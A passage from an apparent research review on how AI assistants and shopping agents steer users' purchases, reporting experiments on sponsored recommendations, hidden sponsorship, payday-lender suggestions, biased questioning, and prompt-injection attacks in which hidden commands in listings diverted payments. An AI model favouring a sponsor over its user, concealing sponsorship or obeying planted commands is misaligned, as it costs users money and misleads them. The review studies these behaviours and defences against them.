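The researchers then gave investors an adviser that promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random. The adviser was either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, the same chatbot presented as a service of the investor's bank, or another participant who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

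| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Person on commission | 80% | 49% |
| None | 64% | 64% |

The chatbot cut mistakes from 36% to 13% when it had good instructions and raised them to 66% when it had bad ones. The ability to persuade is therefore useful or harmful depending on whose interests the assistant serves. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) also found that people chose options with a higher expected value when an algorithm served their interests alone.

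Human advisers moved choices less than the assistant did, in both directions. Greubel and colleagues also tested a smaller group of people who said they worked as financial advisers. This group narrowed the gap but did not close it. A dishonest assistant may therefore be worse for users than a dishonest salesperson, and it can also talk to many more customers.

The investors had very little to lose, though. The payment rules imply that choosing the wrong fund cost someone who paid in 100 units each period about 6 pence on average. Someone choosing a pension has more at stake and might do the sum or ask somebody else. But real fees are harder to compare than two numbers on a screen, and many people choose a pension without doing any sums.

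### Spending more without a sponsor

Assistants can also increase people's spending without being instructed to. In a laboratory experiment, Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used ordinary online search, one used ChatGPT and one used Gemini. A fourth group used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer shoppers towards more expensive products within the budget.

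People with an assistant spent more than those who searched, and the increase was largest with the upselling version, at over a euro on average. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings, so the ratings provide no evidence that the extra money bought better products. However, star ratings are a crude measure of quality and could miss a better fabric or fit.

Zac and Gal offer two explanations. The first is that Amazon's own search favours best-sellers, while the assistants favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. The second is that the upselling version used slightly warmer language, and told one shopper looking for a black T-shirt that paying a bit more might save money in the long run. Only the second involves steering on instruction. The assistants' preference for well-known brands helps those brands even if no one at OpenAI or Google intended it.

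People who used an assistant also reported less trust than those who searched and found the task harder, but they still spent more. This matters for policies that rely on making users more suspicious, because a suspicious shopper still doesn't know which cheaper T-shirt the assistant failed to mention.

Hearing prices instead of reading them can have a similar effect. Park, Han and Sela (2026), in *Splurging with Alexa*, report eleven studies of voice assistants, ten of them experiments. In the main comparisons, one group heard an offer from the assistant and another read the same information on a web page. The voice group chose the more expensive option more often:

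| More expensive option | Voice assistant | Web page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee with a snack | 74% | 60% |
| Stadium seat with a better view | 74% | 20% |
| Faster shipping for an iPad | 52% | 23% |
| Luxury box of chocolates | 52% | 35% |
| Faster shipping for headphones | 34% | 22% |

This is probably because people lose track of prices they have only heard. In the chocolate study, listeners answered an average of 1.35 price questions correctly, compared with 2.47 for readers, but both groups remembered the flavours equally well. A text chatbot with the same iPad script did no better than the web page, at 24%. People still bought more upgrades when they listened and then clicked, but not when they read and then spoke their answer.

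Most of the experiments had around 200 participants, and several results were borderline. The coffee result, from a choice with real money, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Park and colleagues also looked at 15,585 households that rented films through their televisions in 2018. In the six months after a household began using a voice assistant, the average price of its rentals rose by 22% and its total spending by 10%. The study had no comparison group of households without a voice assistant, and people who had just bought a better television, for example, might have started renting newer films anyway.

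The effect may shrink as voice assistants improve. When a person read the script over an audio call, 40% of participants chose faster shipping, compared with 63% for the assistant. Park and colleagues think this is because talking to a person takes less effort. Their assistants followed rigid scripts, whereas current models can repeat a price or answer a question about it. If some of the effect remains, a provider could raise spending by reading hotel prices aloud without changing its ranking, and an audit of the ranking would not detect this.

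### Whether labels and warnings protect users

An obvious remedy is to tell users that a recommendation is sponsored. In the bookshop, sponsored choices were 55.5% with the warning and labels, compared with 61.2% without them. The margin of error on this difference is about 7 percentage points either way, so the warning and labels may have had a modest effect or none. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than the others.

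Some users don't notice the label. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers to everyday requests, such as writing a story or planning meals. In an experiment with 179 people, some got no advertising, some got unlabelled advertising and some got answers with a small "Sponsored" link below them. About half of those with the link said they hadn't noticed it. Only three or four people clicked it, fewer than asked the chatbot to stop advertising.

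The label did affect people's opinion of the chatbot. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising, but they trusted the chatbot less when its advertising was labelled. Labels might therefore discourage steering, even if they don't change users' choices, because providers risk losing users' trust. That risk also gives providers a good reason to make labels easy to miss.

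The fund experiment with the bank's chatbot is also discouraging. Investors knew that a bank representative's bonus depended on which fund they chose, and they followed the chatbot just as much. But nobody told them which fund would trigger the bonus, so they couldn't simply discount advice that favoured that fund.

Warnings have worked much better against political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which models argued against people's views on housing and other political questions. Some participants first read a short warning that companies or others can prompt a model to persuade, and that it may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the model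 would argue for had no detectable further effect. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that what people are told about a chatbot affects how much it persuades them. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no difference (13.1 points), which is unsurprising because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

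A more informative label may not be enough to protect shoppers. The bookshop's customers knew that the chatbot would promote some books and could see which ones. This was more specific than the general political warning, yet it helped people less. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, the labels removed only about a third of the extra sponsored choices that persuasion had produced.

A more likely explanation is that people with a political opinion can rely on it when they distrust the chatbot. A shopper who distrusts the chatbot still has to pick a book, and every description on the screen comes from that chatbot. Salvi and colleagues had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. If this explanation is right, a label would work better alongside neutral descriptions or a second, independent assistant, which an experiment could test fairly cheaply.

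The labels also didn't cover how the model treated the other books. "Sponsored" gives readers a reason to discount praise for one title, but much of the steering seems to have come from faint criticism of its rivals.

### Eight weeks of use instead of one session

All the experiments on shopping and investment measured a single session or choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closest to testing ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant, similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistants argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

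Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation at the end, with people whose assistant had behaved normally until then, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the policy had been on a ballot, the eight weeks would have shifted about 1% of votes and the single conversation about 21%.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. People who had more of these conversations weren't noticeably more persuaded.

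Commercial steering wouldn't face the first obstacle. Someone who asks for a hotel in Lyon has already raised the subject, wants a recommendation and will probably act on it within minutes. The small political effect is therefore weak evidence that steering would have little effect on shopping, where even concealed persuasion moved 14% of readers in one session. The political result is better evidence about an assistant that mentions a brand in unrelated conversations so that people will remember it later.

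Velez and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on how users react over time. People with the steering assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations, even though it rarely steered them. They didn't send significantly fewer messages, but the researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so unlike a provider's customers, they would have lost money by leaving.

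Nobody knows what eight weeks of commercial steering would do. Users might come to trust an assistant that has booked three good hotels and accept its fourth suggestion without thinking. Or they might discover that the sponsored hotels are overpriced and stop listening. People should learn to resist steering faster when they buy something often and can judge it afterwards, like coffee, than when they choose a pension or surgery.

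Among the text chatbots, the largest effects all came from models explicitly told to persuade. In the bookshop experiment, the same models without those instructions barely increased sponsored choices, and in the clothing experiment, the ordinary assistants raised spending less than the upselling one did. The chatbot experiments therefore mainly measure how much a provider could steer people if it tried and its model followed the instructions. Tests on the models themselves are needed to establish how readily they follow such instructions.

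In every experiment, a person made the final choice, usually from options they could see or hear. None tested an agent that picks one option and only asks the user to approve it.

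## Tests of whether models favour a sponsor over the user

Researchers don't need real users to measure how readily a model follows commercial instructions. They give the model instructions from an imaginary provider whose interests conflict with the user's, send it many similar requests and count the answers that favour the provider.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models this way, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In the main test, each model was the booking assistant of a travel site that earned extra commission from some airlines. The model's instructions encouraged but didn't require it to prioritise those airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or one with a similar schedule from another airline at $500 to $700. The sponsors changed at random between trials.

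In a second test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight, and the model could book it or bring up the sponsored one. In a third, the sponsors were unnecessary or harmful. Together the tests cover seven types of conflict. Wu and colleagues derived these from US advertising law and the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as telling the truth and including what the listener needs.

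| What the model did for the sponsor | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brought it up when the user had chosen another | 100% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
| Described it more favourably* | 96% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| Left out its price* | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship* | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
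| Advertised a study service after a maths question it could answer | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggested a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | over 60% | 71% | over 60% | 0–1% |

\* Only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. None made false statements about either flight. The models that hid the price were mostly weaker ones such as GPT-3.5, which did so 92% of the time. Hiding the sponsorship was much more common than hiding the price, at 65% on average. Of these four models, Claude protected the user most in the first and last rows but almost never disclosed the sponsorship, so a model that does well on one kind of conflict may not do well on others.

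The paper calls this "concealment", which may suggest too much intent, since the instructions didn't tell the models to hide the sponsorship and the user didn't ask about it. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The text says that Claude brought up the sponsored flight with 28% of poorer users and 50% of richer ones, but the detailed results, used in the table, range from 56% to 90% depending on the user and the reasoning setting.

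The models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more often to users who seemed richer. On average, they recommended it to 64% of users with well-paid jobs and 49% of those in hardship. The rate fell to 21% when users could afford only the cheaper flight, but was 31% when they couldn't afford either. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to more than 90% of users who couldn't afford either.

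### Whether this is just following instructions

In View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blogger objects that the test only shows that models follow instructions, which is usually what people want, and not that ChatGPT or Grok is steering anyone. The blogger adds that the cheapest flight isn't always best for the user, since a richer traveller might gladly pay more to fly Emirates than British Airways.

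The first objection is correct about products in use, because the researchers wrote the commercial instructions themselves. But obedience can't explain all the results. The same suggestion produced rates from 28% to 83% in the four models above. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A travel site that adds a customer-first instruction without testing it could therefore make things worse.

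The second objection is weaker. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, the airline that a rich traveller preferred was as likely to be selling the cheap flight as the expensive one. A preference for Emirates would explain some individual choices, but not an average preference for whichever airline was the sponsor.

The size of the commission made little difference when *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 79 points. The model evidently wasn't applying the earlier inequality, c > q × V, which compares the provider's commission with the risk of losing a customer. The provider makes that calculation when it decides what to put in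 the instructions.

### Repeating the tests on twelve models

Maier and colleagues repeated the main tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten newer models whose weights anyone can download. The ten newer models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to richer users.

The team's first attempt had given very different results because of three errors in its own software:

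- A second model, acting as judge, had a limit of 64 tokens (word fragments) for each verdict. It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program recorded the answer as unclear. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%.
- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The program saved an empty reply, which the judge never assessed.
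- The judge could read some models' private reasoning, which quoted the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the instructions. It concluded that the user had been told. Concealment appeared to be 3%, when the team expected about 96%.

All three errors made the models look more honest than they were. The original paper didn't describe its software in enough detail to prevent them. A provider testing its own assistant could easily make the same errors and be falsely reassured.

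Even with the errors fixed, the rates depend on which model judges the answers. For the same 1,000 answers, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The rate of concealment varied more, from 5% with one judge to about a third with the other two. The finding that models often favour sponsors is therefore much more reliable than any particular percentage.

### What a user can add to the request

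Maier and colleagues also tried four additions to the user's flight request, each no longer than thirty tokens. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
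| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked on every model, with a worst result of 8%. It combined a table with a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the rule worked almost as well without the table, although the paper's title attributes the effect to the table. Maier and colleagues didn't test a request for a table alone, but it might help, since a user who sees a $600 fare next to a $1,300 one has little need for a recommendation.

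A rule like this is also easier to write for flights that differ mainly in price. Someone looking for a quiet, central hotel in Lyon can't just ask for the cheapest, and an assistant has more room to favour a sponsor in how it interprets "quiet" and "central". The user could still ask for a table of prices, distances and review scores and choose without the recommendation.

Asking the model to be an independent adviser was the least effective. Two of the models hardly changed their behaviour, perhaps because they treated the request as role-play. The role that a provider assigns may matter more. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports that Wadi and Ma varied whom a shopping agent works for in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026). The subtitle of Wadi and Ma's paper calls the result "role-induced sponsorship bias". If roles do have this effect, a model might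 serve a traveller differently as the booking site's assistant than as the traveller's own, even with the same sponsors.

Providers could also make these defences less effective. The instructions in the flight test were only a suggestion, so the user's request didn't have to override a firm order. Maier and colleagues cite work on training models to prioritise a provider's instructions over a user's. Such training has good uses, such as stopping users from talking a shop's assistant into a discount, but it would also help a provider that ordered its model to favour sponsors whatever the user asked. None of these studies tested the counter-prompts against such an order.

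The payday-loan test is more worrying because a comparison would help the user less. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring program counted an answer as a promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the answer advised against it. Maier and colleagues checked 30 answers and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to rule out an overcount several times larger. The true rate is probably still very high.

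They argue that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem, because someone in financial distress can't shop around. That is plausible, but they tested the four additions only on flights. Asking a model to compare the total cost of every way to borrow, and of not borrowing, might well help some people, but it wouldn't help users who didn't think to ask. Claude's near-zero rate in the original study shows that a model can protect users without being asked.

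### Steering through the choice of questions

An assistant can also steer someone before it recommends anything. Li imagines a shopper who can afford either of two pairs of headphones, A and B. Each pair has scores out of 10 for comfort, battery life and a third attribute that Li doesn't name, which could be sound quality.

| | Price | Sound | Comfort | Battery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
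| B (sponsored) | $114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose the shopper gives sound 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. If we weight the scores this way and subtract a little for B's higher price, A's total is 0.760 and B's is 0.525.

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The shopper truthfully answers comfort. A separate program then ranks the products without any information about which one is sponsored. If the program initially treated every mix of preferences as equally likely, it should now give comfort an average weight of one-half, sound one-third and battery life one-sixth. With those weights, B scores about 0.71 and A 0.60, so the program recommends B.

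If the assistant had asked about sound and comfort instead, the shopper would have said sound, and the same program would have recommended A. The products have the same battery score, so the question about battery life could not help choose between them and only got the shopper to say something in favour of comfort.

A shopper who cared 68% about comfort and 22% about sound would have had the same conversation, word for word, and received the same recommendation, but for that person B really is better, by 0.801 to 0.530. A reader of the transcript therefore couldn't tell whether the recommendation was good for the shopper, but could notice that the assistant never asked about sound.

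Li tested this on 40 simulated cases built on the same pattern, using GPT-6 Sol to write the questions. With neutral questions, the ranking model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was still 40% when Li told the questioning model that the platform would benefit from a sale of one product but that it should remain helpful. It rose to 70% only when Li explicitly told the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's. The targeted question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none.

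The test therefore shows that a provider could steer users through questions, but it doesn't show that models do this when they merely know about a sponsor. That is more encouraging than the flight results, though the comparison is limited because Li used a newer model and asked it only to write a question, while the models in the flight test also chose the product. Sponsorship can still influence newer agents. In *CAVEAT* (2026), sponsored slots in a simulated shop cut the rate at which a version of GPT-5.6 bought the best product from 100% to 63%.

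Li also had another model judge 20 of the conversations with targeted questions. It rated every recommendation as consistent with the visible evidence, even though five were clearly worse for the simulated shopper. An audit of the final recommendations alone would therefore have missed the steering. But when the judge assessed whether the questions covered the main trade-off, it marked all 20 conversations as failing.

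A shopper can defend against this by saying what matters most to them, whatever the assistant asks, or by asking how the products differ. This is easy for someone who knows they care about sound quality, but harder for someone buying a first tent, who may be relying on the assistant's questions to learn which attributes matter.

### What no prompt can reveal

All these defences depend on what the assistant has retrieved and will show. In the flight test, asking for a table could reveal the cheaper flight because the model always had it, but this would not work if a booking site had already removed the flight. The sources behind the table may also be unreliable. In *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers planted misleading sources and told a model to reframe the evidence it retrieved. Together, the two changes cut decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for AI agents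 acting on their behalf.

An assistant's denial that a recommendation is sponsored would prove little, because the models in the bookshop experiment followed orders to conceal their intent. An admission would still be useful to a user who asks. The user also can't see what the assistant would have recommended without its commercial instructions.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) showed simulated travellers the same package twice, once with a message from a model that knew about the site's commission and once with a plain list of facts. With the commission-aware message, one model playing the travellers accepted 11 more packages out of 143, an increase of 7.7 percentage points. Another accepted 3.5 points more, a difference too small to be conclusive until Liu added more cases.

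These figures come from travellers who were close to undecided, so the effect on all bookings would probably be smaller. Some of the effect may also come from the livelier writing, since a friendly message from a model with no commission might also sell more than a list of facts. A cleaner test would run the same assistant with and without the commission in its instructions. Outsiders can do this with a model they set up themselves, but to test an assistant already in use, they would need the provider to supply a version without the commission.

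## Simulated markets in which agents do the choosing

Even an agent with no sponsor or commercial instructions may not pick what suits the user best. Researchers test this in mock shops by giving an agent an ordinary request, changing one detail of the page and seeing whether its choice changes.

### Eight products on a page

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. The agent sees eight real products from one category, such as mousepads or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers tell it only that someone wants a good mousepad, for example, and has no particular requirements. The agent then picks a product and explains why.

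Between trials, the software shuffles the products and randomly changes their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. It also randomly assigns three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning that only a few are left. This randomization lets the researchers separate the effect of being in the top row, for example, from the quality of the products there.

They then fit a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose among options, to nearly 4,000 choices per AI model. Each product gets a score:

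U = position + tags + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(reviews) + the product's own appeal

The probability that the agent picks product j is

exp(U<sub>j</sub>) / [exp(U<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(U<sub>8</sub>)]

In the August 2025 trials with GPT-4.1, being in the top row added about 1.05 to a product's score, which multiplied its weight by 2.8. The left-hand column had roughly three times the weight of the right-hand one. With eight identical products in this formula, the top row gets 74% of the sales. The top-left product gets about 37% of all sales and the bottom-right one about 4%. If the choice were random, each product would get 12.5%.

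However, the formula describes choices between products that differ in many ways, and it fails when one product is clearly better. It implies that GPT-4.1 would choose a product that is 10% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones about 14% of the time, but when the researchers tested this, GPT-4.1 chose it almost 99% of the time. Position seems to matter most when products are hard to compare, as they often are in a real shop.

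The next table shows how often models missed a product that was identical to the other seven except for a lower price or a slightly higher rating.

| | Missed a 1% discount | Missed a 10% discount | Missed an extra 0.1 stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 33% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21% | 1% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 7% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 1% | 15% |
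| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models mostly did better, though Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better rating more often than its predecessor. Some models failed to detect the difference. Others detected it but dismissed it, for example by calling the lower price a probable display error or citing a preference for the "standard" price. Missing a 1% discount on a mousepad costs the user a few cents, so these failures matter mainly as a sign of how the models reason.

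### What a good position is worth

The fitted scores also show how much a seller that gains an advantage could raise its price without losing sales, or how much a seller with a disadvantage would have to cut its price to offset it.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
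| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| "Only a few left" tag | −5% | −6% | −14% |

The largest figures are extrapolations, because the software usually kept prices within about a third of the original. The scarcity tag had no statistically clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1.

All three models were less likely to choose a product if it was tagged "Sponsored", but sellers normally buy advertisements to get a better position, and that gain can outweigh the penalty. Moving from the bottom row to the top with the tag attached would still be worth a price increase of about 64% with GPT-4.1 and about 96% with Claude Sonnet 4. With Gemini it would be worth only about 4%, because the penalty cancels most of the benefit of the better position.

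The "Overall Pick" badge is even more useful to a marketplace that wants to favour its own products, because the marketplace decides which products get it and the models treat it as reliable. Human shoppers also respond to such badges.

The best position varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row. A product that sold 4.5% of the time at the bottom right would sell about five times as often there. In a plain text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third. Agents that reach shops through MCP or a shopping protocol receive similar text lists, so better connections to shops won't remove the bias by themselves.

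Telling the agent to ignore position had no significant effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced position bias in Gemini. Telling it to prioritise price as well had a much larger effect on what it bought. A 10% price cut raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by 18% with the ordinary instructions and by 165% with the price instruction. Some position bias remained, but it has less influence when the user states a clear preference.

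ACES left out models that reason at length before answering, on the grounds that they were too slow for shopping. Its results are therefore probably worse than current agents would produce. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models at different levels of reasoning effort with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more extensively than people, and a low rank did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned little. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, but more reasoning reduced this tendency in every model that showed it.

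Newer models still show some of these biases. Besbes and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their summary lists the same broad findings: position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large boost for products the shop endorses. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found large, predictable shifts in agents' choices when they varied prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages.

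### Brands that win by default

In the ACES experiments, agents chose from the same products 1,000 times per category, with only the products' positions shuffled. The agents often bought a few favourites and ignored some products entirely. A brand rarely loses every buyer in a human market, because people's tastes differ. If many shoppers gave the same agent equally vague requests, a seller could lose all of them at once.

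The favourites can also change suddenly when a model is updated. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished model. The best-selling brands of office lamp and toilet paper both changed. One Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, although neither the watch nor its competitors had changed. The preview model had been slightly less likely to choose products in the top row, while the finished model was clearly more likely to choose them. A seller could easily mistake such a shift for a change in what customers want.

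A model may also favour a brand because the name is familiar. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), Chu and Hou gave three models a list of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, reviews and description. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

A cautious person would probably also choose CeraVe over nine unknown creams with the same rating, since a familiar name is some evidence that a product is safe. The more useful finding is that a small advantage could overcome this preference. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand won half of its head-to-head comparisons when its rating was just 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower.

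The results behind those averages differed widely between models. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage tested, it beat the real one 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. Across a wider set of trials, price, rating and reviews explained 82% of the variation in rankings, list position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These shares depend on how much the researchers varied each feature, so brand could matter more in real shops, where competing products often have nearly the same rating.

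### The first offer wins

In a market where businesses also use agents, the user's agent can ask questions and request offers instead of reading a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves flautas and has live music. It searches a directory, writes to some of the restaurants, receives offers from their agents and pays for one.

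The researchers valued a satisfied request at twice the average price of the items. If a suitable meal costs $20 on average, an agent that buys one at that price leaves its customer $20 better off. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, the meal is counted as worth nothing and the customer is $20 worse off.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But when the first search returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and more of those businesses were a poor fit when the list was longer.

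Agents favoured early offers, accepting the first of three 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. The weakest bias was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. But the same model showed almost no bias towards businesses at the top of the search results.

Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would compete on speed instead of quality or price. This warning goes somewhat beyond what the order test showed. The search-position test used identical businesses, and if the offers in the order test were identical too, customers lost nothing by taking the first. A better test would send a good offer quickly and a clearly better one a minute later. Still, the losses from longer lists suggest that agents do accept poor early offers. A traveller's agent could avoid this simply by waiting for all the hotels to reply before comparing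 them.

### What sellers can write to win over an agent

Sellers can make their products more attractive to agents without lying. In ACES, researchers asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite one product's title using only its true features. In three-quarters of cases, sales didn't change significantly. But a leather desk pad's share of sales with GPT-4.1 rose by 22 percentage points when its title put its size, material and non-slip surface first. The same title gained about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and only 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gain that could be due to chance.

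Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) argue in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that counting how often a sales message wins can be misleading. They showed agents two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts," to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time.

Six of the messages won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but their effects were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price. On $100 headphones, the weakest of the six would stop working after a price increase of about $2, and the strongest after about $21. A message that wins nearly every choice at equal prices may therefore do little harm when products differ.

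The researchers also had to correct for position bias. An agent that always picks the first product will choose the one with the message half the time if the message appears equally often in first and second place. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the message had no effect and miss the position bias.

Claims that resemble evidence seem especially effective. When Chu and Hou gave an unknown skincare brand an invented reference to a clinical trial, the brand beat a well-known one 55% of the time with Claude, 69% with GPT and 99% with Gemini. Without such claims, it won about 4% of the time. With warnings that stock was running out, it won only 12% of the time on average. A stronger version of the clinical claim raised the win rate further with GPT but reduced it to 9% with Claude, perhaps because Claude discounted the claim as implausible.

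These claims lose most of their value when every brand makes them. The next table shows what happened when one real brand with a neutral description competed against nine invented brands.

| Invented brands making clinical claims | Real brand's share of recommendations | Average share of each brand making a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 75% | 4% |
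| 9 | 94% | 0.7% |

Once a competitor made a claim, invented brands that made none got no recommendations. Each brand therefore has a reason to make a claim too, even though the famous brand ends up in almost the same position as before. Users are harmed most when only a few sellers make false claims, because those sellers take most of the sales. Checking claims against their sources would help at every stage, and would also benefit honest sellers.

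Models differ more in how they respond to outright attacks. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add fake awards, frightening claims about competitors or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Hidden commands often diverted every payment to the attacker with GPT-4o and two small open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics but sometimes followed the strongest commands.

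A subtler kind of advertising exploits an agent's efforts to keep its user safe. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) combined harmless-looking text in a listing with misleading material planted elsewhere on the web. An agent that looked into the text could then be misled into favouring the advertiser's item. They tested this on cosmetics, supplements, job advertisements and rental listings.

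When the planted material appeared as a search result, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories, while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models usually ranked the item no higher than before. Each company's more capable models were more likely to search, and the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most likely to do so. A more capable agent may therefore be easier to deceive with planted search results, although it resists hidden commands better.

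The researchers supplied the search result themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real search engine would find the planted pages. When the search found nothing, most models ranked the item about as they had before. But the method exposes a gap in marketplaces' rules. These typically ban false claims and attacks on competitors within a listing, and the listing in this experiment contained neither. Marketplaces wrote the rules for human readers and have little experience of what misleads an agent.

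### Shops built to steer

In all these tests, the shop was neutral. *CAVEAT* tests what happens when the shop tries to sell something other than what the user asked for. Its nine mock websites include a general store, a food-delivery service and a short-term accommodation site. An agent browses them as a person would and has to complete the purchase.

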